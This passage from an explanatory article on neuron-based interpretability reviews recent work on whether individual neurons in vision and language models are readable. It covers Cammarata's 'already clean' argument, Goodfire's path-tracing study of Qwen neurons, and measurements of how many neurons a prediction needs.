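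The selection was less subjective in a test on 10,000 addition problems. For each possible last digit, the team found a neuron whose attribution separated sums ending in that digit from the others. For a random pair with one sum of each kind, ranking by attribution put the two kinds in the same order at least 90% of the time. Features for the last digit had also appeared in Anthropic's transcoder graphs. A reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, so Arora and colleagues name grouping neurons and describing them automatically as the main unsolved problems.

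### The car-to-dog circuit read again

Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged the original evidence in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. He writes that he and Olah found the car-to-dog circuit in 2019, that he never saw another like it, and that to his knowledge nobody has published one. They had assumed that later neurons recovered the car from the dog neurons, but he writes that "nothing reads that combination" and now regards the circuit as ordinary generalisation and composition.

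In the invented example above, this would mean the later unit doesn't exist. The weights from the car detector to the dog neurons are the same under both readings, but a researcher would trace them to different nodes. The node is the combination of dog neurons if the car is in superposition, but if Cammarata is right, each dog neuron is its own node and its car input is part of what it does.

The same test applies to Gorton's curve features. A curve whose orientation falls between the preferred orientations of two neurons could weakly excite both, so a weighted sum of the two might respond most strongly to that curve even if no later layer uses the sum. Gorton showed what the new features respond to, but showing that they belong on a path would require finding later units that use them.

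*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) also reports that Cammarata now thinks the cat and car unit responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Olah's team, which included Cammarata, had explicitly ruled out a shared feature in 2020. Drawings of V shapes without a cat or car could help decide between the two readings, as drawn curves did for unit 3b:379.

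Cammarata's broader argument is about architecture. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, and researchers had attributed this to superposition. Cammarata applied changes that engineers have made since InceptionV1 to help deep layers learn, kept the model's size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the last layer's neurons became easy to interpret. He also trained versions of the new network that varied 300-fold in size. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for all cars, while larger ones had separate neurons for different kinds of car.

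The range of sizes is the more informative result because even the smallest versions stayed readable. If networks mix unrelated things when they run short of neurons, those versions should have been the most mixed. However, the improved network is not the one whose circuits researchers traced, and versions with the original architecture still have messy late layers. Cammarata followed their least readable neurons through training and found that they had come to respond to a wider range of related things. Even if he is right about the cause, someone tracing a path through those layers still has to deal with neurons that are hard to label.

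### What a neuron in a language model represents

The case for neurons in language models depends more on judgement. Cammarata cites two discouraging results from 2023. The median neuron in a small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project he had started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

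The neurons of current models can have negative as well as positive activations, and the two signs, called poles, may have different meanings. One of Arora's agreement neurons is positive on the English "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Counting the poles separately makes neurons look cleaner, but it suits path tracing because the researcher knows which sign each neuron had on the prompt.

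Cammarata says the 90% figure shouldn't be taken as precise, because it depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. He thinks most apparent mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron's job grows by small steps. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". The steps make sense, but someone who saw only the first and last examples would call the neuron polysemantic. Tools can also create false mixtures. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated jobs because the researchers' tool looked only at the preceding text. They later noticed that the neuron often predicted that "boat" came next.

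Reactions were mixed. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the post little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work. Hilton's estimate is compatible with the 90% figure, since a researcher could label most neurons and still know very little about how they work together.

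Goodfire followed the essay with a more systematic study of one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) use path tracing to define what a neuron does. They trace which earlier neurons caused each of its important activations and which later neurons used them, then group similar patterns into modes. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. The exceptions include a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes. If a neuron has several modes, its connections on a given prompt can show which one is active, so a path through a polysemantic neuron can still be interpreted.

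Tigges and colleagues tested their written descriptions of neurons by giving them to another model, which could tell from a description alone, with 95% accuracy, whether a neuron would fire in a passage. This test was fairly easy because it used random text for comparison, and random passages seldom resemble the ones a neuron responds to. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that the method could have repaired, so the descriptions capture much of what strong activations do. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

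### One output, several causes

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look at what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what makes it fire. An active neuron always adds the same vector, scaled by its activation. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, though a person who saw only those texts might call it polysemantic. Its automatic label, which describes only when it fires, doesn't mention the name.

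Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The share of neurons that fire for unrelated reasons could be higher, because a neuron with unrelated triggers can pass the test as long as its output has a single meaning. Such a neuron's outgoing connections are easy to interpret, but someone tracing paths has to trace its incoming connections again for each prompt.

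They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. A label should therefore remain valid even for a direct connection between distant layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represented related concepts. So a graph of how a model recalls a fact should contain many parallel paths, and removing one may have little effect.

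A companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. They detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

All these labels depend on the texts that researchers used to find and test them. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks how accurate Goodfire's descriptions are on gibberish, on jailbreak prompts, and on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. This is a serious concern for tracing because researchers most want an explanation when a model does something unexpected, and a label that is accurate on ordinary text may be wrong in those cases. The post also suggests that an explanation should, at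 minimum, predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

### How many neurons a prediction needs

Tigges and colleagues also measured sparsity across the whole model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. The chosen experts in each layer have 4,096 neurons in total. When the team kept the 320 most active neurons for each token and set the rest to zero, the model's loss (its prediction error) rose by only 2.9%. This test does not measure what the 320 neurons represent.

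inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, turned the experiment around. They fixed the acceptable rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token to stay within it. In all four families of dense models, which have no experts, the share of neurons needed fell as models grew. In Gemma 3, it dropped from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold.

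| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Both sides can therefore claim support, because a complete account of one prediction in a larger model involves a smaller share of the neurons but a larger number of them. The number matters more for tracing, since each neuron is a possible node and the number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes.

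A researcher who asks a narrow question can still get a small graph, as with the 200 neurons in Arora's agreement circuits. Those neurons had to preserve only one contrast between two verb forms, with all other neurons held at their average values. The neurons in this table have to preserve the model's predictions on general text, with all others set to zero.

Learned features give far fewer nodes. Ameisen's largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, averages 235 active features per token. The comparison with neurons is unfair, however, because transcoders reach such low numbers by leaving part of the computation to error nodes. Tracing neurons avoids those gaps but leaves researchers with far more nodes to sort through.

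The figure of 320 out of 4,096 also leaves out the shared expert, which processes every token, because Goodfire didn't ablate it. When inneratom-ai included it, the share of active neurons kept under Goodfire's rule rose from about 8% to 18%. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the share needed from 18% to 12%.

Some of the apparent selectivity of neurons in mixture-of-experts models may come from the router. In two such models, expert neurons looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router had sent them. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity. Its next study will have people or models label neurons to test Cammarata's 90% figure.
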